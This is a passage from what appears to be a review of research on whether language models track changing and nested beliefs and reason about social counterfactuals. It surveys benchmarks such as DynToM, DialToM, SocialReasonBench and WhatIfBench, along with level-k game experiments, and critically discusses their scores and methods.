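A bigger worry is that no people took the test and language models checked the questions. A score of 27.7% is close to what we would see if many of the questions about earlier beliefs had no clear answer. In one template, the model must give a person's "belief" or "intention" before a given turn, but isn't told what that belief or intention was about. Only about a fifth of the questions concern beliefs, and the rest cover intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge. The before-and-after questions also cover only a person's own state of mind, so none is about what Ana used to think Carla thought. The researchers also acknowledge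 that words like "Actually" may signal the changes.

The six models were GPT-4o mini, two Mistral models and three Llama models, all small or old by late-2026 standards. Nobody appears to have published DToM-Track scores for newer ones. Some recent tests separate present from past, but they cover facts and preferences rather than beliefs. *DSV-Mem* (2026) has 100 questions about the current state of professional records and 100 about a past state, such as the budget just before a project changed scope. *CALM* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents that keeps old records and decides which ones to use for each question. The system beat the best alternative by 9.26 points on past states and 3.71 points on current ones.

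### Do new beliefs crowd out old ones?

Nguyen and colleagues explain their results with two ideas from research on human memory. Recency bias is the tendency to give too much weight to whatever came last. Interference happens when similar memories compete, so that learning a new version of something makes the old version harder to retrieve.

Tests with plain facts give this account little support. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models lists in which 46 categories, such as "visual art", each received one value after another. They asked for either the first value or the latest. With three values per category, the models averaged about 94% on both. As the lists grew, all 39 models remembered the first value better than the latest. With 300 values per category, they got about 25% of the first values right and 3% of the latest. Wang and Sun (2025), in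 *Unable to Forget*, had already found that models often return old values when asked for the latest, and that telling them to ignore the old ones barely helps.

So interference is real, but in these lists old values interfere with recall of new ones, the reverse of what DToM-Track seems to show. This interference also takes far more updates than a short conversation contains. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, which recalled 59% of first values when each category had three values, but only 12.1% of earlier beliefs in DToM-Track. Lists and conversations differ in many ways, but this gap suggests that the difficulty lies partly in working out the earlier belief from what people say, or in the questions themselves. Asking the same before-and-after questions about plain facts in the same conversations would help settle which explanation is right.

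### Changes across linked scenes

DynToM, an older benchmark, spreads the changes over several scenes. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind*, used GPT-4 Turbo to write 1,100 stories and had people check them. Each story has five linked scenes between two characters, and the main character's beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions change along the way. The 78,100 multiple-choice questions are of four types:

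- What is the character's state of mind in a given scene?
- Did it change between one scene and the next?
- Why did it change?
- How did it develop over all five scenes?

In one story, John feels inferior in the first scene but respected in the second, because Beverly has praised his expertise. The wrong answer options come from elsewhere in the same story, so a model that tracks what happened but not when can easily choose one.

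GPT-4o scored 64.0%, the highest of the ten models, while ten graduate students averaged 77.7%. The students' scores dropped only slightly between questions about beliefs in a single scene and questions about changes in belief, from 83.8% to 77.6%, while GPT-4o's dropped from 80.9% to 44.5%. When Xiao and colleagues grouped each question about a change with the questions about the states it depended on, GPT-4o answered every question in a group correctly only 13% to 17% of the time.

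Still, 80.9% is a good score for beliefs in a single scene, since many of those beliefs had changed in later scenes. GPT-4o is stronger than the models in the DToM-Track study, but the clearly separated scenes may also have helped, because "in scene 2" identifies a moment more clearly than "before the update".

DynToM also provides some evidence that later events make earlier changes harder for models to track. In stories with seven scenes, GPT-4o correctly answered only 26% of the questions about changes between the third and fourth scenes. When the researchers cut everything after the fourth scene, it got 47% right. Simple recency bias doesn't seem to explain this, because GPT-4o did better on changes between the first two scenes than on any later ones. The reason may be that models often have trouble with material in the middle of a long text, and cutting the later scenes moved the fourth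 scene to the end.

Newer models score much higher. In *Beyond Large Language Models*, Wang and Tong (2026) tested four general-purpose models on 1,420 questions from 20 of the stories. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 84.35% correct, while a system the researchers built to track mental states got 96.48%. But Gemini got only 43.75% of the "why" questions right. The published percentages imply that there were 320 of these, so it got about 96% of the others right. This weakness matters for counterfactuals because explaining why a belief changed means identifying what it depended on.

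Small models still do poorly on the whole test. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested three, which scored between 13.0% and 35.7%. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 19.7% to 32.6% when it was shown questions from the same story along with their answers.

Wang and Tong also wrote two histories that differed in one important early detail and then continued with identical events. A model that kept track of the difference should have predicted different thoughts and behavior at the end. Gemini did, but the difference it predicted was too small. GPT-6 Luna, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash drifted towards the same predictions for both histories. The test used only one pair of stories, but the same mistake would ruin the answer to a social counterfactual, which requires carrying a small early change through to the end.

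### From a state of mind to what happens next

Models can be good at inferring what someone would have believed but bad at predicting what that person would then have done. On a test with simple stories, Saxena and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B identified 99.4% of mental states but predicted only 28.9% of the resulting behavior. Reminding the model of the mental state raised its score on behavior to 63.2%, so a large part of the problem was that it didn't use what it could already identify.

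In *DialToM*, Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap in real conversations between people, from counselling, emotional support and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. In the first task, a model reads part of a conversation and identifies what a speaker believes, wants, intends, feels or knows, or how much the speaker trusts the other person. In the second, it sees only a written profile of these six things and chooses which of four continuations of the conversation fits.

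Most of the 14 models scored at least 80% on the first task but no more than about 25% on the second, where guessing would give 25%. GPT-5 scored about 95% on the first and 16% on the second. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, with about 83% on the second task. Even on the first task, several models did worse on questions about trust. GPT-4.1, for example, got 78% of the trust questions right and at least 96% of every other kind.

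Scores well below chance suggest that the wrong options, which GPT-4o wrote to resemble the right one, misled the models. When Yadav and colleagues replaced those options with continuations from unrelated conversations, GPT-5's score on the counselling items rose from 15% to 95%. So the model could match a profile to a topic but couldn't tell apart several plausible continuations on the same topic.

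It is less clear how well people can do this. The human checkers often disagreed about the second task, and the test includes only 523 of the 1,000 items they saw. On a small sample of 20 items, a professional counsellor got all of them right and one of the researchers got 16, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. The task is therefore possible for an expert, but 20 counselling items are too few to infer much about the rest.

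Hiding the conversation also makes the task unlike most real ones. On a sample of 100 items, restoring the conversation raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 27.9% to 65.0%. GPT-5 still scored only 22.5%, so missing context can't explain its failure. The scores with the conversation restored are more relevant to an assistant that has been present throughout.

### Days and months

The best evidence on longer periods concerns one person's preferences. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulated six months of conversations between an assistant and each of 360 users. Occasionally an event in a user's life changes a preference, and the user mentions the event without stating the new preference. For example, one user enjoys Socratic discussion but wants direct answers after becoming a chief executive. The model must choose the response that suits the user now from five options, one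 of which suits the old preference.

The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% of the 4,245 questions right. The score is low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had all got wrong without seeing the conversations. When a preference had changed, every model chose the outdated answer more often than if its errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers. But the effect was small, with the outdated answer making up 29.2% of errors on average instead of 25%. Accuracy was also only 2.7 points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones, so most of the errors must have had other causes.

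Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 28.5% and 63.5% on 200 questions about changed preferences. Length wasn't the main problem, since giving them only the relevant conversations didn't help. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. This may help explain why models seem to favor new beliefs in DToM-Track, where the speaker announces the change, and old preferences in HorizonBench, where the model has to infer it.

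*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tested older models, such as GPT-4o, on opinions that changed over 10 to 50 simulated sessions. The models that adapted most readily to a user also tended to drift with the user's opinions, while those that stuck closer to the facts missed genuine changes of mind.

Researchers know very little about nested beliefs over such periods. Both of these benchmarks follow one simulated user's own preferences or opinions. Li and colleagues also surveyed 160 real people over 13 weeks, but asked them about their own preferences, not what they thought of each other. Researchers still have almost no measurements of cases like Mathur and colleagues' example, in which a patient and an assistive agent each revise their view of the other between meetings.

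## Can models say how a social situation would have gone otherwise?

*Better Think Thrice* (2026) points out that counterfactual outcomes are unobservable by definition. For example, nobody can observe what Ana would have done if Ben had copied Carla openly. A false-belief test avoids this problem because the story contains the answer. A test of social counterfactuals needs another source of right answers, and what a good score means depends on that source.

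The simplest way to get correct answers to counterfactual questions is to use a scene that follows fixed rules. In *CARD* (2026), a test of models that take both images and text, a program runs a short scene in which characters cooperate to get a traveller through a gate. It then runs the scene again without the cooperative act, for example by stopping the traveller three squares short of the gate, and recomputes the answers. Some should stay the same, such as whether a character can see enough to know what happened, because that depends only on who is in view. The answers are certain to be correct, but they cover only first-order beliefs in a very small world. A model can also answer questions about each version separately, without working out how one would have turned into the other.

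### Answers from a branching game

Games with branching stories show what would have happened if the player had chosen differently. *SocialReasonBench* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses *Detroit: Become Human*, a game about androids and humans in which the player's decisions affect how characters treat each other. Each of its 32 chapters has an official flowchart of the possible paths, and players have posted videos of themselves replaying decisions to show the different branches. For example, one clip may show a character agreeing to a request, and another may show what happens when the character refuses.

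AI models built most of the test. One picked out clips around important decisions. Another noted what the game recorded at each decision, such as a fall in trust between two characters, and what the other choices would have led to. A third wrote a question with one right answer and five wrong ones. The researchers then removed duplicates and checked the rest, which left 532 questions from 730 candidate clips. Fifty of the questions are counterfactual, and another 95 are about which earlier decision or condition led to a given outcome. The rest are about things like intentions, emotions and relationships.

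The game is well known and has many online guides, so a model might remember the plot instead of reasoning about it. To make remembering harder, the researchers renamed the characters, organizations and places in the text. The android Connor became "Agent Alpha", the company CyberLife became "OmniCorp", and "android" became "synthetic agent". But they didn't change the video, so a model might still recognize the game from it.

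The table shows the percentage of right answers to three kinds of question. Guessing would give about 17%.

| | Input | What does the character intend? | What led to this? | What would have happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Video with sound | 93.2 | 86.3 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Video with sound | 83.8 | 70.5 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32 silent frames | 82.4 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32 silent frames | 85.1 | 55.8 | 50.0 |
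| Gemini 3 Flash | Video with sound | 79.7 | 64.2 | 46.0 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 32 silent frames | 75.7 | 38.9 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | Video with sound | 73.0 | 37.9 | 36.0 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | Video with sound | 60.8 | 27.4 | 26.0 |
| ARC-Hunyuan-Video | Video with sound | 24.3 | 30.5 | 22.0 |

### What would have happened with the helicopter?

In one scene, Agent Alpha can agree to send away a police helicopter or refuse. The decision affects how agitated another character, Agent Beta, becomes and whether Alpha's mission is likely to succeed. The model reads the version in which Alpha sends the helicopter away and must identify what refusing would most directly have caused. The correct answer, taken from the other branch, is that the helicopter's continued presence would have put more psychological pressure on Beta. GPT-4o chose an answer based on how real police units work, about the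 wind from the rotor blades.

Huang and colleagues also reversed the question. They gave the model the outcome of the branch in which the helicopter stays and asked which earlier event best explained it. The correct answer is Alpha's refusal, but the model often blamed Beta's personality.

Each wrong option in the test represents a particular kind of mistake. Suppose the question were "Why did Ana write to Carla?", and the right answer were that she couldn't see Carla's name on Ben's email. The five kinds of wrong answer would look like this:

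- **Reading too much into what is visible.** Ana was frowning, so she must have been upset.
- **Inventing an event.** Carla had asked Ana to keep her informed.
- **Exaggerating a real action.** Ana was trying to undermine Ben.
- **Applying an outside rule.** Companies usually require staff to confirm a change of room.
- **Blaming personality.** Ana is a busybody.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often made mistakes by applying outside rules or by inferring too much from what they could see. The smaller open-weight model in this comparison more often invented events.

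Choosing the rotor wind is a different mistake from inventing an event. Real helicopters produce a lot of wind, but the game's writers decided what happens in it, so a model can lose points for a reasonable prediction about the real world. People's high score suggests that the clips usually contain enough clues to the intended answer. Still, the questions test whether a model can work out how this story continues, which depends only partly on how people behave.

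### How much do these scores tell us?

Gemini 3 Pro answered 31 of the 50 counterfactual questions correctly (62%), with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 74%. The interval for people is 76% to 94%. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because there were only 50 questions.

Counterfactuals may not be especially hard for the best model. Huang and colleagues combined the counterfactual questions with those about earlier causes and compared them with questions about intentions, likely behavior and emotions. Six of the eight models did significantly worse on the counterfactual and causal questions, while people did not. GPT-4o scored 54% on them, compared with 78% on the others. Gemini 3 Pro scored 68%, compared with 73%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

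The human score comes from five of the researchers, one of whom had played the game. They did not answer questions whose official answers they had checked, but they knew how the test worked. On 50 questions that all five answered, their scores ranged from 80% to 96%, and all five agreed on only 26.

Comparisons between models are weaker still, because some received video with sound while others got 32 silent frames. Removing the sound lowered Gemini 3 Pro's overall score by about 6 points, so the models without it were probably at a disadvantage. Gemini models also helped write the questions, which could have favored the two Gemini models tested. Most of the models were also old. The versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which helped build the test, is newer than any model tested. The scores therefore show a gap for these models, but may be a poor guide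 to the best current ones.

### Answers from real policies

Researchers can sometimes estimate what would have happened to real people without a policy by comparing groups it affected with similar groups it didn't. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) used published studies of this kind to write 40 questions about the effects of policies. GPT-5.2 got 96.3% right, Claude Sonnet 4.5 79.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 74.7% and GPT-4.1 67.6%.

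One of the hardest questions is about a daycare center that started fining parents for picking up their children late. Lateness went up, because parents who had felt obliged to be on time now saw lateness as something they could pay for. The answer to this social counterfactual depends on how people understand the change, and only 39% of answers across models and prompts were right. The surprising result doesn't fully explain the low score. When models had to say whether something went up, down or stayed the same, they got 69% right when the finding contradicted common sense and 68% when it agreed with it.

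Working through the problem step by step helped more with the unsurprising findings (27 points) than with the surprising ones (14 points). A false claim that analysts agreed the policy had no effect cut overall accuracy from 81% to 57%.

These questions use real behavior, which is a big advantage over a game. But the studies are well known, so models may have read the results. He found no link between how often a study had been cited and how well models did on it, which is some evidence against simple recall, though 40 questions are too few to settle the matter. The studies also measure average effects. They show that fines made lateness more common, but not whether a particular parent who came late on Tuesday would have been on time without the fine. The question about one parent is more like the one about Ana, whose note gives information about her in particular.

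### Marking the explanation

Some counterfactual questions have no single right answer. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" One good answer might discuss the slower spread of mobile internet, and another how people would have arranged to meet. The researchers therefore grade the explanation instead of the conclusion.

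The WhatIfBench test has 220 questions adapted from websites such as Quora and the *xkcd* cartoonist's *What If?*. Of these, 113 are about science and technology, 79 are about history and society, and 28 mix the two. Models answer in prose, and GPT-5.4 marks each answer in two ways.

For the first score, GPT-5.4 breaks the answer into claims and draws arrows between them to make a causal graph. It then checks whether the answer supports each causal arrow. Suppose the answer is that without smartphones, fewer people would have had maps with them, so more would have got lost, and that taxis would have been cheaper. If the graph has one arrow from fewer maps to getting lost and another from getting lost to cheaper taxis, the answer supports only the first, because it mentions cheaper taxis without linking them to getting lost. The score is the share of causal arrows that the answer supports,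 here 50%.

The second score is based on a list of requirements written for each question, such as keeping to the premise, explaining the important mechanisms and stating what is uncertain. GPT-5.4 rates the answer from 1 to 10 on each requirement. The final score is the average of the two scores, each out of 100.

| Model | Causal links | Requirements | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.94 | 63.31 | 64.62 |
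| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.39 | 54.82 | 59.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.43 | 52.24 | 56.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.78 | 54.50 | 55.12 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.07 | 46.45 | 52.26 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.07 | 49.92 | 51.99 |

All six models did worse on questions about history and society than on questions about science and technology, by 8 to 16 points for causal links and 2 to 5 points for the requirements. This may be because consequences are harder to trace when they depend on how people react to each other, but the two sets of questions may also differ in other ways.

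Wang and colleagues also examined the answers that scored below 60. The most common problem for every model was a missing or unsupported causal link, which appeared in 49% to 70% of these answers. Another problem was drifting from the premise, which affected about 15% of GPT-5.5's low-scoring answers and 30% to 39% of the other models'. In the moved meeting, an answer would be missing a causal link if it said that copying Carla openly would have made the note unnecessary but left out that Ana would have seen Carla's name. An answer would drift from the premise if it supposed that Ben copied Carla openly but still had Ana write her note.

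The causal-link score measures whether an answer supports its own links, not whether they are true, which is an important weakness that the researchers acknowledge. For example, an answer could explain clearly that an open copy would have offended Ana, that she would therefore have complained to Ben, and that he would then have cancelled the meeting. Every link could count as supported, even though nothing in the story suggests that Ana would be offended. The list of requirements might catch this, but only if it covers Ana's reaction.

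The marking is reasonably close to human judgment. GPT-5.4's final scores had a correlation of 0.83 with people's, compared with 0.94 between people. But people who checked the graphs judged about one arrow in ten invalid, so some of the "unsupported" links may be GPT-5.4's mistakes. We also don't know how people would score on these questions, so it is hard to say how good 64.62 is. And most of the social questions are about states, wars and institutions, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model could work out what Ana would have thought.

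### Changing a simulated person's mind

A simulation can provide a correct answer about an individual, because the researchers know what each simulated person wants and believes. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) simulates people walking to 24 places, grouped by activity, such as getting food or attending class. Each walker has fixed preferences and may wrongly think some places are closed.

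The researchers trained a small neural network to predict where these walkers are going. From a walker's past journeys, the network estimates what the walker likes and which places the walker thinks are open. It combines those estimates with the observed part of the current journey to make its prediction. Because the estimates are separate from the rest of the network, the researchers can change one and see how the prediction changes.

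Changing desires worked well, but changing beliefs had much less effect. Replacing a walker's estimated preferences with those of someone looking for a different activity raised the probability of going to a place for that activity by about 14 to 34 percentage points on average. Marking the walker's real destination as closed in the walker's estimated beliefs lowered its predicted probability by only 1.5 points for familiar walkers and 2.4 points for new ones.

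These falls are in the right direction but far too small. Walkers in the simulation never choose a place they think is closed, so the probability should have fallen to zero. Halfway through the journey, the network's first guess was normally right about 36% of the time, so the average probability it gave to the real destination was very unlikely to be as low as 2%. The network seems to have kept giving more weight to the direction of the walk than to the changed belief.

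Doering and colleagues then ran a stricter check. They made the same change to the simulated walker, used the simulation to generate a new destination, and compared that destination with the network's prediction. Depending on the conditions, the two matched exactly in 6% to 22% of cases, and the simulation's destination was among the network's top five in 33% to 47%. Random guessing would give about 4% and 21%. The best results came from changing desires in a version of the simulation with more false beliefs. Exact agreement never exceeded 9% for changes to beliefs.

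Even a perfect network would often predict the wrong place, because the simulation chooses at random among the places that suit the walker. Exact agreement is therefore a harsh measure, and agreement within the top five is more useful. The results show that changing an estimated desire or belief can shift a prediction towards what the simulated person would do, more often than chance would explain, but they don't show that the network can reliably predict that person's behavior, especially after a change of belief.

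The check also differs slightly from the question about Ana. It changes the walker's mind halfway through a journey and simulates what happens next, whereas we want to know what Ana would have done if her belief had been different from the start. The simulation also chooses the destination afresh, so it doesn't keep the chance factors behind the original choice, as if we had redrawn Ana's mood that day before asking about her note. The study doesn't show how well any system handles what people think of each other, because the network isn't a language model, the walkers don't interact, and all their beliefs are about places.

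### Can a language model's architecture do the first step?

Pearl's method starts by inferring hidden facts from what actually happened. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, tested whether small networks could learn to do this with numbers. Suppose that y is always twice x plus a hidden amount, which varies from case to case. In one case x was 3 and y was 7, so the hidden amount must have been 1. If x had been 5, y would have been 11. Someone who skipped the first step and used only the general rule would say 10. If β is the number that multiplies x (here 2), the right answer is

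y′ = y + β(x′ − x) = 7 + 2 × (5 − 3) = 11,

where x′ and y′ are the values in the altered case.

The networks had to work out β from a list of examples and then answer a question about one of them. All the types of network that the researchers compared could learn to do this. The most accurate was a transformer with a design like that of GPT-2, an early language model. Removing its attention layers, which let a transformer compare and copy information from different parts of its input, stopped it from improving when given more examples. Transformers with more layers did better, as did those trained on more varied data.

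The researchers also tested a sequence in which each step affects the next, using simulated populations of predators and prey. The network received a record of how one pair of populations changed over time, then had to predict how they would have changed from different starting numbers with the same random disturbances. Transformers and older recurrent networks learned this task with similar accuracy.

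So these architectures can learn to carry hidden facts into an altered case when researchers train them to do so. This makes it less likely that models fail on social counterfactuals because their basic design prevents them from succeeding. But Miller and colleagues trained their networks only on numbers. Their explanation of how the task can work also assumes that the observations determine the hidden amount exactly. This is rarely true of people. Ana's note, for example, could reflect either her character or her mood.

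### Does an identical copy need help?

An older experiment avoided the measurement problem by asking models about other models, which researchers can run both with and without a change. Mukherjee and Chang (2024), in *Silico-centric Theory of Mind*, told GPT-4 Turbo that another AI was about to take a test in which it had to explain why characters in short stories say things that aren't literally true. GPT-4 Turbo had to decide whether extra instructions would help that AI, and write them only if they would. In one version, they added that the other AI was an identical copy.

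GPT-4 Turbo wrote instructions in all 250 trials of both versions. They averaged 2,918 characters when the prompt didn't mention a copy and 3,049 when it did. Another copy, acting as a referee, judged the instructions useful in every trial, but they made almost no difference to the scores. Copies without instructions averaged 1.962 out of 2, while those with instructions averaged 1.966 and 1.963.

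Mukherjee and Chang conclude that the model failed to understand its copy. They argue that any instructions must be redundant because the copy already knows everything the model knows. That argument is too strong, because instructions can help a model use what it already knows, which is why asking models to work through a problem step by step often raises their scores. GPT-4 Turbo may simply not have realized that its copy would get nearly everything right without instructions, or it may have treated a question about instructions as a request to write some. The result is about a model from 2024, and the experiment included no newer ones.

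The experiment resembles a test of nested beliefs because the model has to think about how its copy will think about the characters in the stories. But the question is whether help would improve the copy's score, not how one person's belief about another's belief would have differed.

### No test of nested beliefs turned up

No published test appears to measure whether models can say how second-order or deeper beliefs would have changed in a different social situation. Searches of research preprints turned up none, though one may exist elsewhere. Such a test would include questions like "If Ben had copied Carla openly, where would Ana have thought that Carla expected the meeting to be?"

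Several studies look close at first because they use the word "counterfactual", but they mean other things by it:

- Bawatneh and colleagues mark some beliefs as counterfactual, meaning that they belong to something hypothetical or to a game of pretend. A model has to recognize such a belief, not work out what someone would have believed after a change.
- Yadav and colleagues use the word for a state of mind that is obviously false given the conversation, which they had a model write.
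- *EgoToM* (2025), a test based on videos filmed from a person's own point of view, includes "counterfactual" beliefs as wrong options in multiple-choice questions.
- Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ToM-agent*, describe a method in which an AI agent predicts what someone will say, compares this with what they do say, and uses the difference to improve its picture of what they think.

Wang and Tong's comparison of two histories with one early difference comes closer, but they did not design it to test deeper beliefs. Separate scores on nested beliefs and counterfactuals can't fill the gap, because a model might do well on both and still fail to combine them. For example, it might correctly answer that Ana thinks Carla is uninformed, and that an open copy would have let Ana see Carla's name, but still give Ana the same belief about Carla in the counterfactual.

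## Do models use nested reasoning when they act?

Someone can correctly say what another person believes but fail to act on it. For example, if Ben had told only Ana about the move, someone could correctly say that Carla still expects Room 1 and then wait for her outside Room 2. The tests described so far mostly ask what people believe. Other tests give a model a task and check whether its choices depend on those beliefs.

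### Answering and acting

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) gives models the same problems as actions and as questions. In the action version, a model gets a goal, such as making Liam believe that Ava is in the break room, and must achieve it by moving people and objects around. In the question version, it reads a story in which events have already produced those beliefs, and says who believes what. The goals involve beliefs up to second order, and the table covers the 440 goals that involve a false belief.

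| Model | Question version | Action version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |

The model that answered questions best performed worst when it had to act. Some of the gap comes from planning, because a model that acts has to make every part of a goal true at once. But planning doesn't explain the results for GPT-5, which achieved 74 goals whose question versions it failed, and failed 62 goals whose question versions it passed.

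*SimpleToM* (2024) distinguished "explicit" theory of mind (inferring what a character knows) from "applied" theory of mind (using that inference to predict or judge behavior). On its stories, Llama 3.1 8B almost always identified what a character knew but rarely predicted what the character would do. Saxena and colleagues also found that improving one use of a belief can harm another. Showing the model example questions with answers more than doubled its score on predicting behavior but lowered its score on judging that behavior from 26.2% to 14.0%.

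*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible reasons for such gaps. A model may lack the ability, may have it but not use it unprompted, or may represent beliefs internally without using them to choose an action. Reminding Llama of the character's mental state helped a lot, which fits the second reason. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the third. It found that agents in simple grid worlds often represented relevant information more reliably than they acted on it, but that information was about the grid, not about other people's beliefs.

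### Level-k play

Researchers can try to infer from a player's moves in a game how deeply the player reasons about the other players. The usual tool is the level-k model. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and makes the best reply, a level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 1, and so on. A level-k player therefore has a belief of order k about what people will choose.

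In the guessing game, where the target is two-thirds of the average, a level-0 player picks at random, which gives 50 on average. A level-k player then picks

50 × (2/3)ᵏ,

which is 33.3 at level 1, 22.2 at level 2 and 14.8 at level 3. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, cites a mean first guess of 36.7 from a 1995 experiment with people. No level picks 36.7. The mean combines people who reason to different depths.

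Cognitive hierarchy models allow for this mixture by assuming that each player believes the others are spread over all the lower levels, rather than all one level down. A player who thinks half the others are at level 0 and half at level 1 expects an average of 41.7, and so picks 27.8.

### When one move fits several levels

Suppose Ana and Carla each claim some of ten biscuits, and get what they claimed only if the claims add up to ten or less. A level-0 player claims six. A level-1 player expects this and claims the other four. A level-2 player expects a claim of four and claims six, just like the level-0 player. If Ana claims six, we can't tell whether she has thought about Carla's reasoning or not thought about Carla at all.

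Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, point out this flaw in a negotiation game that other researchers had used to measure how deeply models reason. Famous games have a further problem, which is that a model may have read the answers. Zhang and Sarkar therefore built one new game and adapted three old ones so that each level has its own move:

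- **Request game.** Two players each ask for 50 to 70 points and receive them. Asking for exactly 2 less than the other player earns 24 extra, and asking for exactly 1 less earns 8 extra.
- **Auction.** Two players bid from 0 to 10 for a prize worth 12, and both pay their bids.
- **Demand game.** Two players each demand 1 to 20 from a prize of 20. If the demands fit within the prize, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, the lower demand earns 80% of its value and the higher one earns nothing.
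- **Ring game.** Five players sit in a ring and each choose a number from 1 to 20, which they receive as points. Choosing exactly 3 less than the left neighbor earns 10 extra, and exactly 7 more than the right neighbor earns 3 extra.

Four models played against opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the correct replies were at levels 1 to 10. In the "recursive" condition, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned. In the "inductive" condition, the model instead saw 30 of the opponent's past choices, which included some random variation. The table averages the four models' scores, using the least random histories.

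| Game | Moves from level 0 upwards | Recursive | Inductive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 70, 68, 66 … 50 | 79.5% | 85.5% |
| Auction | 0, 1, 2 … 10 | 81.3% | 14.0% |
| Demand | 20, 19, 18 … 11, 9 | 76.8% | 1.5% |
| Ring | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13 | 71.2% | 61.5% |

In the first three games, a model could work out one step and then continue the pattern. This shortcut mostly fails in the ring game. A model that kept subtracting 3 would go from 11 to 8, but the best reply to 11 is 18. It would get only three of the nine scored levels right. Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between 71% and 87% in the recursive condition, so they must usually have done more than continue a pattern.

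Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 41% to 54% in the recursive condition, but at least 91% of its moves in every game were within one level of the correct level. It worked out each reply correctly but stopped one step early at the deeper levels. Its errors begin around where the prompts switch from describing the opponent in words to giving a level number, so the change in wording may have caused them.

In the recursive condition, the models' moves also matched what they said they expected from the opponent. So when someone tells a model how its opponent thinks, it can reason through many steps and act on the result.

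### Was the inductive test fair?

Zhang and Sarkar conclude that models become much less accurate when they have to infer the opponent's level from past play. The scoring may exaggerate the drop, because a move counts as correct if it is the best reply to the opponent's most common choice, but a sensible player also allows for the other choices.

In the demand game, a level-1 opponent most often demands 19 but frequently demands less. The official answer is 18. Using the formula that generated the histories, I calculate that demanding 18 would earn about 5.9 on average and demanding 15 about 10.5. In the auction, the most profitable bid is often one above the official answer, and 78% to 90% of the models' bids were within one level of that answer. In the request game, where the models scored well, nearly all of an opponent's past choices are the same number. The low scores in the other games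 are therefore weak evidence that models can't learn from past play.

Models did better in the inductive condition when their written reasoning mentioned what the opponent expected them to do. DeepSeek, for example, got 21.4% of these trials right, compared with 10.4% of the others. Thinking about the opponent's expectations may not have caused the difference, because models may do so more often when the history is easier to read.

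### Reasoning about others or continuing a pattern?

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, tried to separate these explanations with a game for 50 copies of GPT-5. In each of six rounds, every agent sees a price p and decides whether to join a project. An agent who joins gets

θ + βN − p,

where θ is the agent's private value, N is the number who join, and β measures how much each agent benefits from the others joining. If 20 agents join, this benefit is worth 5 points when β is 0.25 and 15 points when β is 0.75. A higher β therefore makes it more important to predict what the others will do.

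In equilibrium, the number who join depends only on the current price. Liu and colleagues reasoned that the order of earlier prices should affect agents who continue a trend but not agents who reason about each other. They compared steadily rising or falling prices with prices that jumped around. The table shows how far the number of participants typically was from equilibrium.

| Prices | β = 0.25, no history | β = 0.25, three rounds of history | β = 0.75, three rounds of history |
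|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 6.2 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Falling | 9.0 | 2.1 | 6.4 |
| Jumping, "converging" | 15.9 | 7.3 | 14.2 |
| Jumping, "diverging" | 17.2 | 3.3 | 8.8 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents' behavior looks more like extrapolation, because the benefit of history "largely" disappears when prices jump. Their figures don't support this well. With the "diverging" prices, three rounds of history cut the error from 17.2 to 3.3. The first column, for agents with no history, is also puzzling. These agents can't know the order of the prices, and every condition used the same prices, so something besides history must have varied for their errors to differ by a factor of almost three.

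The equilibrium is also a questionable standard, because if the other agents aren't playing it, an agent that reasons well about them should use their past behavior to predict what they will do next. The clearest result is that the agents did worse when they depended more on each other. With isolated prices and no history, raising β from 0.25 to 0.75 increased the error from 6.7 to 14.0.

### Do larger models reason more deeply?

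Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open-weight models, and concluded that each model plays at a fixed level that depends mainly on its size. In the guessing game, guesses fell towards deeper levels as size increased across four of the six models. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9 in one compressed version and 44.5 in a less compressed one. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, guessed 44.4 every time, which is hard to interpret because it is shallower than level 1 if we start from 50 but exactly two steps down if we start from 100.

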